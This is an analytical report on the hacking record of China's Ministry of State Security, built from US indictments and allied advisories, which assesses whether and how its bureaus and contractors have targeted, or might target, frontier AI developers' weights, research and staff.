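# What the hacking record of China's Ministry of State Security implies for frontier AI developers

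## What is the MSS, and what does a frontier AI developer hold that it might want?

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service and secret police. Since 2017, US prosecutors have published criminal charges against hackers who work for the ministry's regional arms, and US and allied security agencies have published technical warnings about them. Much of what the public knows about whom these hackers target and what they steal comes from these documents. The documents matter to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, because these companies own things that a foreign intelligence service might steal. But most of the recorded hacking was against other kinds of organisation, so it is hard to judge how much the record can tell an AI developer about its own risk.

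### The ministry and its bureaus

China's leaders set up the MSS in July 1983. *State security departments* (Joske, 2023) traces its staff to two main sources, the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department, which spied abroad, and units of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The MSS still does both kinds of work. According to *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025), its officers recruit agents overseas and penetrate foreign governments, and at home they use police powers against spies and dissidents. Other parts of the Chinese state hack too. The police ministry also buys stolen data, and for years outside observers thought the army's hacking was more significant than the MSS's. Evidence that an intrusion came from China therefore doesn't establish that the MSS was responsible.

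Joske credits the ministry's regional agencies, rather than its Beijing headquarters, with most of its foreign intelligence operations, and estimates that together they have perhaps ten times the headquarters' staff. Every province has a state security department, and the four cities that rank as provinces, including Shanghai, each have a state security bureau. This report calls them all bureaus, as most writers on the subject do, though the headquarters also has at least 20 numbered units called bureaus. When Joske wrote in 2023, governments and security analysts had traced cyber-attacks to bureaus in Sichuan, Guangdong, Hainan, Shandong and Tianjin, but nobody had publicly attributed one to the headquarters. US indictments have since added Hubei and Shanghai.

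What these bureaus' hacking reveals depends partly on how tightly Beijing controls them. *Everything We Know about China's Secretive State Security Bureau* (The National Interest, 2017) describes them as "almost like little intelligence services". That was fair for most of their history, when local party committees picked the bureau chiefs and paid the salaries, and the ministry supplemented the budget for operations. In one city bureau in Guangxi, operations accounted for 1.43 million renminbi a year and administration for 40.4 million.

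Schwarck (2024), in *The Power Vertical*, argues that reforms in 2016 and 2017 ended this arrangement and gave the ministry control of appointments, budgets and oversight. He concedes that direct evidence of the change is sparse. He also thinks the bureaus still take some requests from local governments, because they still have seats on local security committees. If he is right, a bureau's choice of target is now better evidence of what Beijing wants than it was in 2010. But much of the hacking in the indictments began before the change.

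### Officers, front companies and contractors

The hackers who work for the MSS are often not its officers. Some work for front companies. According to a Justice Department indictment of seven hackers, unsealed in 2024, the ministry's Hubei department created a firm in Wuhan in about 2010 whose business licence listed research and technology consulting, but whose actual business was breaking into computers. Prosecutors say the defendants were part of a single group around the firm, along with dozens of intelligence officers, contract hackers and support staff.

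Other contractors are real businesses with many customers. The best documented is i-Soon, a Chinese security company that at times had more than 100 employees. It worked with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police ministry, and the Justice Department alleges that it charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. According to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025), the Chinese government buys hacking this way because the companies advertise legitimate security services, which lets it plausibly deny what they do on its behalf.

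Sometimes an officer gives a precise order. In the Shanghai case, prosecutors allege, an officer told a contractor which researchers' mailboxes to open. Hackers also act without orders. *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, a Justice Department press release from April 2026, describes companies and freelancers who "cast a wide net" for vulnerable computers, break in, and only then look for something the government might buy. There is also a trade in tools and access. One Nanjing company with business ties to MSS units also took subcontracts from larger firms, and its hackers bought and sold access to victims' networks through freelance brokers.

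An AI developer could thus become a target because a ministry officer asks for its secrets, or because a hacker guesses that somebody would pay for them. In the second case, nobody in the ministry needs to have chosen the target.

### What indictments and advisories are

An indictment is a formal accusation of crime. In the U.S. federal system, according to the U.S. Courts, prosecutors present their evidence to a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens. At least 12 of them must find probable cause to believe that a crime took place and that the accused committed it. Neither the accused nor a defence lawyer is in the room. The grand jury does not decide guilt, as the U.S. Courts' handbook for jurors stresses.

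Charges normally face a harder test later, when the defence can challenge the evidence at trial or the defendant pleads guilty and admits to a statement of facts. Most people charged in the MSS hacking cases are in China, beyond the reach of US courts, so neither happens. But a US jury convicted an officer of the Jiangsu department in 2021, in a case about aviation secrets, and Italy extradited Xu Zewei, the contractor in the Shanghai case, to Houston in April 2026. Xu pleaded not guilty and maintains that the Italian police arrested the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). His co-defendant was still at large in October, when the State Department offered $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*).

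Indictments are still useful evidence. Prosecutors have to be ready to prove the charges if a defendant ever appears in court, and they tend to include details that can be checked, such as dates, company names and the text of messages. But an indictment is one side's account, and in most of these cases nobody has yet had the chance to contest it.

Security agencies publish advisories for a different purpose, which is to help defenders recognise a group of hackers and keep them out. A recent example is the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), about the Nanjing company mentioned above. In 36 pages the three agencies list the company's business partners, give a dated timeline of its targets, explain its tools, and supply technical traces, such as internet addresses, that victims can search for in their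 own logs. They base this on "incident response and investigative techniques" and say little more about their evidence. No grand jury reviews an advisory. A network administrator can check the technical traces, but has to take the attribution, meaning the judgement about who was behind the attack, largely on trust.

Press releases need more care than either. In August 2026 the Justice Department listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the same Nanjing group's victims. Two days later it changed the text to call them targets, only some of which the hackers had breached (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). The advisory had made this distinction, at least for the Senate, where the agencies recorded a scan for weaknesses and a failed attempt to get in. A count of "victims" that includes failed attempts will make hackers look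 more successful than they were.

### What a frontier AI developer holds

| What the developer holds | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Run the model on other computers, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring |
| Research secrets: unpublished methods, data recipes and test results | Train a comparable model with fewer failed experiments |
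| Source code | Copy the software that trains and runs the models, and search it for flaws to use in a later break-in |
| Training data | Train a rival model without paying to collect, license or write the same material |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Build better computing hardware, or look for weak points in the developer's own |
| Customer data, including what people type into the models | Learn what companies, officials and private individuals are working on or worried about |
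| Staff communications | Follow the research as employees discuss it, and pick out people to deceive, recruit or threaten |
| Unpublished findings on software flaws and encryption | Break into other organisations through holes that nobody has closed, or read messages that their senders believe are secure |

Most of the right-hand column is inferred from what such material contains. The entry for weights has firmer support from a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts about how to protect model weights. Making a frontier model takes computing power, data and a long series of improvements in method, and the weights are the result. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. They still need enough computing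 power to run the model, and they need its architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training starts, though they may be able to work that out from the weights.

Weights are also awkward to steal. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing while they are being copied out. An architecture is tiny by comparison. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize it, and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights, including those who look for improvements to the model and those who make it run efficiently. The same must be true of many research secrets. Training data is less obviously worth stealing, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a thief could do the same.

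There is at least indirect evidence that the MSS has a use for some of the more mundane items. i-Soon sold email inboxes to its customers at a known price, and an AI researcher's inbox will contain research secrets. According to the FBI and its partners, as of September 2021 a Chinese state testing centre was giving software flaws to an MSS unit for review before making them public.

Joske and Jeon believe that the MSS has probably created a headquarters unit for big data and artificial intelligence in the past decade, and that the unit's data likely includes hacked datasets. The finding is tentative because part of their evidence is a 2019 job advertisement from a research institute under an unnamed ministry. If it is correct, the MSS is equipped to use stolen customer records in bulk. It could also use a stolen model itself, rather than only passing it to Chinese companies.

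### Three steps from the record to AI

The argument that AI developers should expect the MSS to target them has three steps: the MSS would want what they hold, could get it, and has tried to. People often assert all three together, but each needs its own evidence.

In the Hubei indictment, prosecutors wrote that the MSS and its regional departments sought "scientific and technical information of value to the PRC", as well as intellectual property that could help Chinese firms. Model weights and research secrets fit that description, but so does nearly everything else a technology company owns. The description is too broad to show that AI models are a collection priority, a kind of information that the service has decided to seek. It is even weaker evidence of tasking, the order, request or incentive that sends a particular hacker after a particular company. A service might also want a model's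 abilities but see no need to steal the weights, if it expected Chinese companies to come close enough to matching those abilities by easier means such as distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

Whether the MSS could get these things depends on its hackers' abilities, the developer's defences and which assets the hackers are after. The indictments and advisories describe what the bureaus' hackers can do, or could do at the time, against defence contractors, universities and law firms. A method that works for stealing email from a server may not help with stealing terabytes of weights from a separate, closely monitored system.

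The remaining claim is that the MSS has already tried to steal what AI developers hold. Good evidence of this would also be strong evidence that the MSS wants it. Such evidence must show an intrusion or attempted intrusion against an AI developer and attribute it to the MSS or one of its bureaus. Security companies often call a group only "China-nexus", which means it is linked to China in some way, without naming an agency. The absence of a public case would prove little, because a victim may not have noticed the theft or may have kept quiet about it.

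Even a confirmed break-in by an MSS contractor would not by itself show that the MSS wanted an AI developer's models. The Justice Department calls the contractors' approach "largely indiscriminate" and says much of what they steal is of no interest to the Chinese government. They might have broken in because someone wanted the models, or because the developer was slow to update a server. What the intruders did once inside is better evidence of what they wanted. Prosecutors allege that when Xu and his associates got into the mailboxes of an international law firm, they searched for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

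## Which industries and what kinds of information does the record name?

Between November 2017 and July 2025, US prosecutors made public several criminal cases against hackers whom officials or outside researchers connect to the MSS. The table below compares nine of these cases. It omits others, such as the September 2020 charges against a group known as APT41. In six of the nine, prosecutors name the bureau they think was behind the hacking. A seventh involves i-Soon, the company that sold stolen email to bureaus of both the MSS and the police ministry. In the remaining two, prosecutors don't mention the MSS, so those cases are weaker evidence of what it wants.

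The oldest case is one of those two. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* (November 2017), three men at Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, broke into Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the technology company Trimble. The announcement describes commercial theft and names no government agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) notes that the indictment doesn't mention the MSS either, and says only that Boyusec is believed to work for it.

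The second is against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, two freelancers whom security firms place in a group called APT27. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of the pair, made public in March 2025, describes sales of stolen data to unnamed customers. The closest link to the Chinese state it describes is a former member of the army who took part. The pair's link to the MSS is through i-Soon. The FBI reported that Zhou once worked in i-Soon's strategic consulting division, and that on at least one occasion he and an i-Soon employee sold data that Yin had stolen.

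| Case | Charges made public | Bureau | Years of hacking | Industries and other targets named | Information taken or sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec | November 2017 | None; MSS not mentioned | 2011–2017 | Financial analysis, engineering, positioning technology | Economic analyses in an employee's email, energy and transport data, trade secrets on satellite navigation |
| Jiangsu | October 2018 | Jiangsu department | 2010–2015 | Aerospace, gas turbines, computer technology | Commercial data, above all on an airliner engine |
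| Tianjin (APT10) | December 2018 | Tianjin bureau | 2006–2018 | More than 45 technology companies and US agencies; managed service providers and their clients | Technical and business data, personal details of US Navy staff |
| Guangdong | July 2020 | Guangdong department | 2009–2020 | Manufacturing, defence, engineering, software, games, drugs, medical devices, solar energy; dissidents | Source code, weapon designs, drug chemistry, test results, private email |
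| Hainan (APT40) | July 2021 | Hainan department | 2011–2018 | Aviation, defence, education, government, healthcare, biopharmaceuticals, maritime | Submersible and vehicle technology, chemical formulas, genetic-sequencing data, disease research |
| Hubei (APT31) | March 2024 | Hubei department | 2010–2024 | Defence, IT, telecoms, manufacturing, trade, finance, consulting, law, research; politicians and activists | Email, call records, trade secrets, economic plans |
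| i-Soon | March 2025 | At least 43 MSS and police bureaus | 2016–2023 | News media, religious groups, governments, one university; dissidents | Mostly email |
| Yin and Zhou (APT27) | March 2025 | None; MSS not mentioned | 2013–2024 | Technology, defence, law, healthcare, local government, think tanks | Think-tank papers, foreign-ministry data, files on weapons and warships |
| Shanghai (Xu Zewei) | July 2025 | Shanghai bureau | 2020–2021 | Universities, a law firm | COVID-19 research, email |

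In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018), the count of "more than 45" targets in the Tianjin case includes both companies and US government agencies. The case is often summed up as an attack on 45 technology companies, however, and a Department of Justice notice about the two defendants refers to at least 45 companies.

The dates in the second column can also mislead, because prosecutors sometimes keep charges secret for years in the hope of an arrest. A grand jury charged Xu, the contractor in the Shanghai case, in November 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The charges became public only after Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025 as he got off a plane from China. In April 2026, after his extradition, the department reported that he was in custody awaiting a detention hearing.

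### How many cases name each sector

Five of the nine cases name aerospace: Jiangsu, Tianjin, Guangdong, Hainan and Hubei. The Jiangsu case is almost entirely about aerospace. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, officers of the Jiangsu department and their hackers spent more than five years trying to steal the technology behind a turbofan engine that a French manufacturer with an office in Jiangsu was developing with an American company. The hackers broke into the French firm, with help from two of its employees, and into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. Dark Reading's *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign* puts the total at 13 companies. Over the same period, a Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a comparable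 engine. No other case has such a close match between what the hackers were after and what a particular Chinese company needed.

The other four aerospace cases are broader. The Tianjin hackers stole data from seven aviation, space or satellite companies and two NASA centres. The Hainan group took information on servicing commercial aircraft, and the Hubei group hacked a company in Oklahoma that makes flight simulators for the US armed forces. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of two hackers who worked with the Guangdong department lists a Texas firm's proposals for space and satellite projects.

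Much of this overlaps with defence, which also appears in five cases (the same ones, but with Yin and Zhou in place of Jiangsu). The Guangdong hackers stole information from defence contractors about several systems, including one for countering chemical weapons and another for linking ships with helicopters.

Biomedicine appears in six cases, although three of them add little. The Hubei charges mention research hospitals in New York and Massachusetts but not what the hackers took. Yin's group got into a university health system, but prosecutors don't name anything it took. In the Tianjin case, the technology companies include drug makers, and the service providers' clients include a healthcare company and a biotechnology company.

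The evidence from Guangdong, Hainan and Shanghai is much better. The Guangdong hackers took the chemical structure of anti-infective agents, the process for making them and test results from a drug company in Massachusetts. Prosecutors say a competitor could use this information to concentrate on the most promising research without paying for the work that had identified it. The hackers also looked for weaknesses at several firms working on COVID-19, but prosecutors don't allege that they got in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, from July 2021, lists research on Ebola, MERS, HIV/AIDS, Marburg and tularemia among the Hainan group's targets, along with genetic-sequencing technology that the group stole. The theft of COVID-19 research is one of the two main allegations in the Shanghai case.

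Only one of the nine cases suggests that the hackers targeted semiconductors, and the evidence is thin. The phrase "computer processor technology" appears twice in the Tianjin indictment, once in a list of industries that the hackers targeted and once in a list of at least 25 technology companies whose computers they got into. Prosecutors separately list the victims from which the hackers are known to have stolen data, and that list includes no chip company. So none of the nine cases identifies a stolen chip design or names a chip company. The closest example is a set of circuit-board designs for antennas, which the Guangdong hackers took from a Californian defence firm. The MSS may well have hacked chip makers, but evidence for that would have to come from outside these charges.

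Managed service providers, the firms that run other organisations' computer systems, appear in three cases. The Tianjin hackers used one with offices in New York to reach its clients in at least 12 countries, including a global financial institution, a biotechnology company and a mining company. Between about 2017 and 2019, the Hubei group broke into seven providers. Through one in California, it reached the networks of as many as seven customers, including a nuclear engineering company and three more service providers. Yin and Zhou's group used stolen customer passwords to get into a company that hosts email for other businesses.

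Hackers mostly use a service provider to reach its customers' data, so the choice of provider reveals little about which industries the MSS cares about. The Guangdong hackers also went through a third party when they broke into a testing laboratory and stole its clients' files, including those of two drug companies. The record is less clear about cloud companies. The providers in these cases ran networks, servers and email for their customers, and prosecutors identify none of them as one of the large cloud platforms where AI developers rent computing power.

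Universities appear in five cases, all made public since 2021: Hainan, Hubei, i-Soon, Yin and Zhou, and Shanghai. When prosecutors identify the subject of the research, it is nearly always medical. The Hainan group sought research on infectious diseases, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the universities in the Shanghai case are among the victims of a campaign that included COVID-19 researchers. In the indictment of Yin and Zhou, prosecutors describe only one academic victim, the health system already mentioned. i-Soon's hackers got into about 21 accounts at a state research university in early 2020, copied data from several of its systems, and broke into a web server for its health sciences centre. The Hubei charges mention two universities without giving a research subject. The university cases therefore largely overlap with the biomedicine cases, and none of the charges refers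 to a computer science department.

"Technology firms" is the broadest category and probably the least useful. Six cases include such firms: Boyusec, Jiangsu, Tianjin, Guangdong, Hubei, and Yin and Zhou. The firms range from Trimble, which lost hundreds of files on a project to make location data on mobile devices more accurate, to an unnamed San Diego company whose website the Jiangsu hackers wanted partly so they could attack its visitors. Those in the Hubei case include a leading Californian software maker, a supplier of 5G equipment and a company that sells multi-factor authentication, which adds an extra check at login.

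The most detailed evidence is from the Guangdong case, in which prosecutors list 25 victims and the kind of data stolen from most of them. The two hackers took source code from six victims and unfinished program code from a seventh. One of the six was a medical-device company in Massachusetts, which lost the source code and algorithms that made its devices work, though it had taken care not to show them to its manufacturing partner in China. The hackers also took the code and algorithms of fluid-flow simulation software from a Belgian company. Prosecutors say the pair "typically stole the kinds of information with which their victims were most closely associated".

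Source code, algorithms and test results are the items in the record that most resemble an AI developer's research secrets. Two victims worked on AI, a cancer-research firm in Britain and a machine-learning laboratory in Virginia. But it isn't clear that the MSS wanted any of the source code. The Guangdong hackers also stole for their own profit. Months after taking one software company's source code, one of them emailed its staff and threatened to publish the code unless they paid him $15,000. Prosecutors' examples of company data that interested the MSS are all military, and prosecutors don't trace any of the source code to the ministry.

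### The advisories

Advisories from security agencies cover more hackers than the indictments do, but they usually contain less about what the hackers stole. Some also attribute the hacking to the MSS much more directly than others.

In April 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security warned of a campaign against IT service providers, with victims in IT, energy, healthcare, communications and manufacturing. It published further advice for providers and their customers in October 2018. Neither document named China when first published. Prosecutors publicly accused the Tianjin bureau in the December 2018 indictment, which describes two of the malicious programs from the 2017 warning, PlugX and RedLeaves.

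In September 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named the ministry in the title of an advisory, *Chinese Ministry of State Security-Affiliated Cyber Threat Actor Activity*. The advisory is mostly about attempts to get into US government agencies. Its list of industries repeats the one in the Guangdong charges from two months earlier, so it shouldn't count as a second source for them.

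On July 19, 2021, the United States and its allies issued coordinated statements about Chinese hacking. The White House blamed hackers affiliated with the MSS for the mass break-ins to Microsoft Exchange email servers earlier that year. Prosecutors later charged Xu in that campaign, known as Hafnium. The European Union more cautiously referred to hacking from Chinese territory. As the U.S. Department of Justice noted that day, CISA and the FBI also published an advisory about the Hainan group, which they attributed to the state security department there.

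Another US advisory from the same day, by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, attributes hacking to "Chinese state-sponsored" groups in general, a phrase that also covers the army. The targets it lists best fit the usual idea of what Chinese intelligence is looking for, and include managed service providers, semiconductor companies, defence contractors, universities and medical institutions. Because the list isn't specific to the MSS, it would be a mistake to quote it as a description of the ministry, and especially to use it to fill the gap on semiconductors.

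Australia led the next major advisory, issued in July 2024 with agencies from seven other countries. It again covers the Hainan group, which the agencies say works for the MSS and takes its orders from the Hainan department. They describe two break-ins in Australia in technical detail, mainly to help defenders, and add little about which industries the group prefers.

Agencies from 13 countries backed the telecoms advisory of August 2025, which names telecommunications, government, transport, hotels and military networks as targets. They say the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence follow people's communications and movements. They link the hacking to three Chinese companies that supply both the army and the MSS, but don't say which of the two ordered any particular break-in.

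### What a list of strategic industries leaves out

The cases involve more than the technology theft that the sectors above suggest. Six of the nine include government bodies among the victims, three include dissidents, activists or religious figures, and three include law firms. Only in the Boyusec and Jiangsu charges are all the named victims companies.

The i-Soon case has the most lopsided set of targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of the company's staff describes its attacks under 13 headings. Twelve concern governments, news organisations, religious bodies or critics of the Chinese government, the thirteenth is the state university, and no technology company appears. The victims include a US religious organisation with millions of members, a Hong Kong newspaper and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India and Indonesia. i-Soon also obtained the medical records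 of a religious leader living abroad. Its hackers sent false login pages to more than a hundred email accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency but got nothing.

Some of that tilt comes from i-Soon's other main customer, the police ministry. Both of the Chinese officers charged in the case belong to it, and most of the orders that prosecutors describe came from police officers who wanted to find or silence dissidents. But in 2018 the MSS bought access to mailboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry, apparently for their correspondence with the US State Department, which is ordinary foreign intelligence. Staff at i-Soon later tried to interest several MSS bureaus in email from the New York State Assembly.

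The Hubei case is also heavily political and has no such complication. Over about four months in 2018, the group sent more than 10,000 emails with hidden tracking links to senior US officials and people around them, according to the Justice Department. It also wrote to the spouses of senators and White House officials. In 2021 it targeted every member from the EU in an international group of parliamentarians critical of China.

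The same indictment lists companies and institutions that the Hubei hackers got into. The list has 34 entries, some of which cover several organisations. Thirteen entries are in IT or telecoms. Another 13 are in manufacturing, trade, finance, consulting or law, including a steel company, a clothing company, a financial ratings company and an advertising agency. Only four are in defence and four in research.

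Context explains a few of the more surprising targets. Prosecutors connect the hacking of the steel company to the tariff that the United States put on imported steel in March 2018. China promised a "major response", and within hours the hackers had registered a web address that imitated the company's own. They later used it to control malicious software on the company's network. Intruders also got into a manufacturing lobby group's network that summer and concentrated on three executives and a board member. The Hainan group collected information to help Chinese state companies win contracts abroad, such as for high-speed railways. Prosecutors don't explain why the clothing company and the advertising agency were targeted, and the reason may be an ordinary one.

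Three of the 25 numbered victims in the Guangdong table are games companies, in California, Sweden and Lithuania, and one of them lost the source code of an unreleased game. That is as many as the pharmaceutical and solar companies combined. Eight of the 25, including the games companies, make software. The table leaves out the individuals whose email the same hackers gave to the ministry, including a community organiser in Hong Kong, the pastor of a church in Xi'an and a former Tiananmen Square protester who had corresponded with the Dalai Lama's office.

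The documents don't support a single overall percentage for political and miscellaneous targets. Prosecutors describe the Guangdong table as a small part of hundreds of victims, and the Hubei list as a selection. They presumably chose victims they could describe in public and whose losses they could prove. A count of organisations would also give a clothing company that lost nothing important the same weight as a defence contractor. The best available figures are therefore for single cases: 12 of 13 headings for i-Soon, and 13 of 34 entries for the Hubei group's manufacturing, trade, finance, consulting and law victims.

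### What changed between 2017 and 2025

The earliest charges mainly concern commercial and technical information. The Boyusec and Jiangsu cases involve only companies, and the main exception in the Tianjin case is the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel. Dissidents first appear as targets in the Guangdong charges of 2020. Much of the 2024 Hubei indictment and nearly all of the 2025 i-Soon indictment concern the email of politicians, officials and critics of China.

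At least part of the shift from technology to politics in the record comes from what US prosecutors decided to charge and publish. The dates of the hacking don't support the conclusion that the MSS itself moved from one to the other. The Guangdong pair started in 2009 and the Hubei group in about 2010, so both were active at the same time as the hackers in the earlier cases. The Hubei group sent its emails to the White House in the summer of 2018, a few months before the Jiangsu charges appeared.

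Attribution has changed more clearly. In 2017 prosecutors described Boyusec without mentioning any agency. A year later they named the Jiangsu department and two of its officers. In the 2025 cases they named the MSS again, but mostly as one customer in a market. Flashpoint's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) reproduces the announcement of the charges against i-Soon, Yin and Zhou. In it, the Justice Department says that Yin and Zhou "targeted broadly" to make money, and that only some of their customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. Their victims are therefore a poor guide to what the ministry wants. The short list of engine companies in the Jiangsu case is better evidence than the much longer lists that came later, because officers ran that operation.

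For AI developers, the record's main limitation is its age. The charges contain very little evidence of which technologies the bureaus have pursued since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The latest thefts of technical data that prosecutors date individually seem to have happened in 2020, when the Guangdong hackers were inside the network of a Spanish electronics and defence firm and Yin was copying files from a foreign conglomerate that had folders on warship design. Most of the later individually dated events involve mailboxes or government networks. The Hubei group was reading a former US Cabinet member's personal email in 2022 and an ambassador's until early 2023, and prosecutors link Yin to the break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024. The Hubei list of companies runs to November 2023 but gives no separate dates, and the break-ins on it that prosecutors date elsewhere in the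 indictment happened years earlier.

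## Have AI organisations already been targeted?

Hackers linked to China have targeted AI organisations several times, but there seems to be no public case of the MSS or one of its bureaus breaking into a frontier AI developer. US prosecutors tie two break-ins at AI organisations to named MSS bureaus, but neither victim appears to be a frontier developer. Hackers targeted OpenAI's staff in 2024, but the companies that investigated couldn't say which Chinese agency, if any, the hackers worked for.

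The table below compares the five clearest cases. Indictments describe the break-ins in Virginia and Britain. The email-security company Proofpoint and OpenAI's own account, *SweetSpecter* (2024), describe the attempt on OpenAI. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the campaign against policy experts, and Google reported the thefts from research bodies.

| Target | When | Who identified the hackers, and as whom | Bureau named | Did they get in? | What they took |
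|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning laboratory, Virginia | Between 2010 and November 2023 | US prosecutors: the Hubei group (APT31) | Hubei department | Yes | Not stated |
| AI and cancer-research firm, Britain | April 2020 | US prosecutors: the two Guangdong hackers | Guangdong department | Yes | No theft alleged |
| OpenAI employees | May 2024 | Proofpoint and OpenAI: a group called SweetSpecter | None | No, according to OpenAI | Nothing |
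| US experts on AI policy | February 2026, and from July 2026 | Proofpoint: a group it calls TA419 | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| US and Canadian research bodies | 2023–2025 | Google: a group it calls UNC6508 | None | Yes | Data; unclear whether any was AI research |

### The two victims in the indictments

The Virginia laboratory is one of the 34 entries on the Justice Department's list of companies and institutions hacked by the Hubei group. Prosecutors write that the hackers "gained access" to everything on the list, not just that they tried. They describe the victim only as "a machine learning laboratory based in Virginia" and don't say when the break-in happened or what the hackers copied, if anything. The laboratory also doesn't appear in the indictment's long series of dated acts by the hackers.

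Only about the last year of the period the list covers came after the release of ChatGPT. Before then, "machine learning" could mean many things, including fraud detection and speech recognition, and the laboratory may never have worked on anything like a frontier model.

It's also unclear how the hackers came to target the laboratory. They may have picked it on purpose. In December 2014 two of them were keeping an encrypted list of 12 American organisations, which they researched and which the group attacked until at least 2018. Prosecutors don't name the 12. Alternatively, the group may have reached the laboratory through one of the managed service providers it broke into, since a small laboratory might well pay another company to run its computers. The laboratory is in Virginia, as are the Pentagon and the CIA, so the hackers could also have been after work it did for the government. However,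 prosecutors listed it under research, with universities and hospitals, and listed defence contractors separately.

The evidence about the British firm is better, though it still doesn't show a theft. In the U.S. Department of Justice's table of Guangdong victims, prosecutors describe Victim 25 as a "U.K. artificial intelligence and cancer research firm" and allege only that the hackers compromised its network in April 2020. They also allege only a compromise at two Dutch companies and an Australian solar business, but they accuse the hackers of stealing about 900 gigabytes of documents from a Spanish defence firm. Prosecutors may not have known what the hackers did after breaking into the British firm, since they filed the indictment on July 7, 2020, about three months later.

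The same indictment includes a charge of conspiring to steal trade secrets from eight of the victims. All eight are in the United States, so the British firm's absence from the list is only weak evidence that its trade secrets weren't a target.

Prosecutors give one technical detail, which is that Li Xiaoyu, one of the two hackers, used a web shell on the firm's network on April 1, 2020. A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a server to send it commands later. The web address suggests that this one was on a server running Confluence, which teams use to share notes and documents. At an AI company, such a server could hold a lot of research secrets. But Li had used the same kind of web shell on an Australian defence contractor's Confluence server a year earlier, and the pair usually got in through publicly known flaws in popular software. The firm may have become a victim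 partly because it was slow to update a server.

If Li did choose the firm deliberately, its medical work is a more likely reason than its AI. In late January 2020 he looked for weaknesses at a Maryland biotechnology company that had announced COVID-19 vaccine research less than a week earlier. He also scouted a vaccine developer in Massachusetts. On February 1 he targeted a Californian company that had announced work on antiviral drugs the previous day. In May he targeted a maker of COVID-19 tests, and in June a biotechnology firm specialising in cancer treatment. A company that applies AI to cancer fits this pattern, although prosecutors don't say it worked on COVID-19. No other victim in the table is an AI company.

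The pair may still have been interested partly in AI, since they typically stole whatever a victim was best known for. Prosecutors don't say whether the hackers meant to sell what they found here or give it to the MSS.

The British public learned of the case partly as an attack on AI. BreakingNews.ie (2020) reported that Dominic Raab, then foreign secretary, was "deeply concerned" by a hacking campaign whose targets included a British artificial intelligence firm. In the quoted statement, Raab mentioned commercial, medical and academic institutions and the pandemic response, but not AI.

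### The attempt on OpenAI's staff

The 2024 case is much stronger evidence that somebody wanted what a frontier developer holds. In May of that year, Proofpoint reported a phishing campaign (deceptive emails designed to infect a computer or steal a password) against fewer than ten people. All seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted that Proofpoint didn't name the organisation.

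In October, OpenAI disclosed that a group called SweetSpecter had sent malicious emails to some of its employees in May. This was almost certainly the campaign described in Proofpoint's report rather than a second attack. The month and the malware match, Proofpoint was already using nearly the same name for the group, and Proofpoint supplied the pictures of the email that OpenAI used.

The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip", which contained a disguised shortcut. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages while installing a program called SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st can record keystrokes, take screenshots, copy files and run whatever commands the hackers send. Proofpoint described neither the program nor the method of delivering it as technically sophisticated.

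OpenAI says its existing security controls blocked the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. It learned of the campaign from an outside source and then contacted the people it thought the hackers had targeted. The hackers also wrote to personal email accounts, which a company's filters don't protect. OpenAI says the attempts on its employees' accounts failed, but it doesn't explain what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts.

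Proofpoint thought the hackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI, because they targeted a small number of people, all AI experts, and because of what their emails said. The hackers asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel" and showed an interest in a particular piece of software. Proofpoint's inference is reasonable, since a hacker who writes to fewer than ten people at one organisation has probably chosen that organisation, unlike a contractor who scans the internet for unpatched servers.

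Proofpoint's suggestion about the timing is less convincing. It noted that the campaign coincided with a May 8 Reuters report on US plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and said such restrictions might lead hackers to target people with access to the technology. But Proofpoint first saw most of the campaign's files that same day, so the hackers had probably prepared the attack before the report came out. They could still have been reacting to earlier US restrictions.

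The evidence about who the attackers were is thin. Cisco Talos, the security arm of the network company Cisco, had linked SugarGh0st to Chinese speakers because earlier attacks contained traces of Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces and said it had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on an assessment from a source it didn't name.

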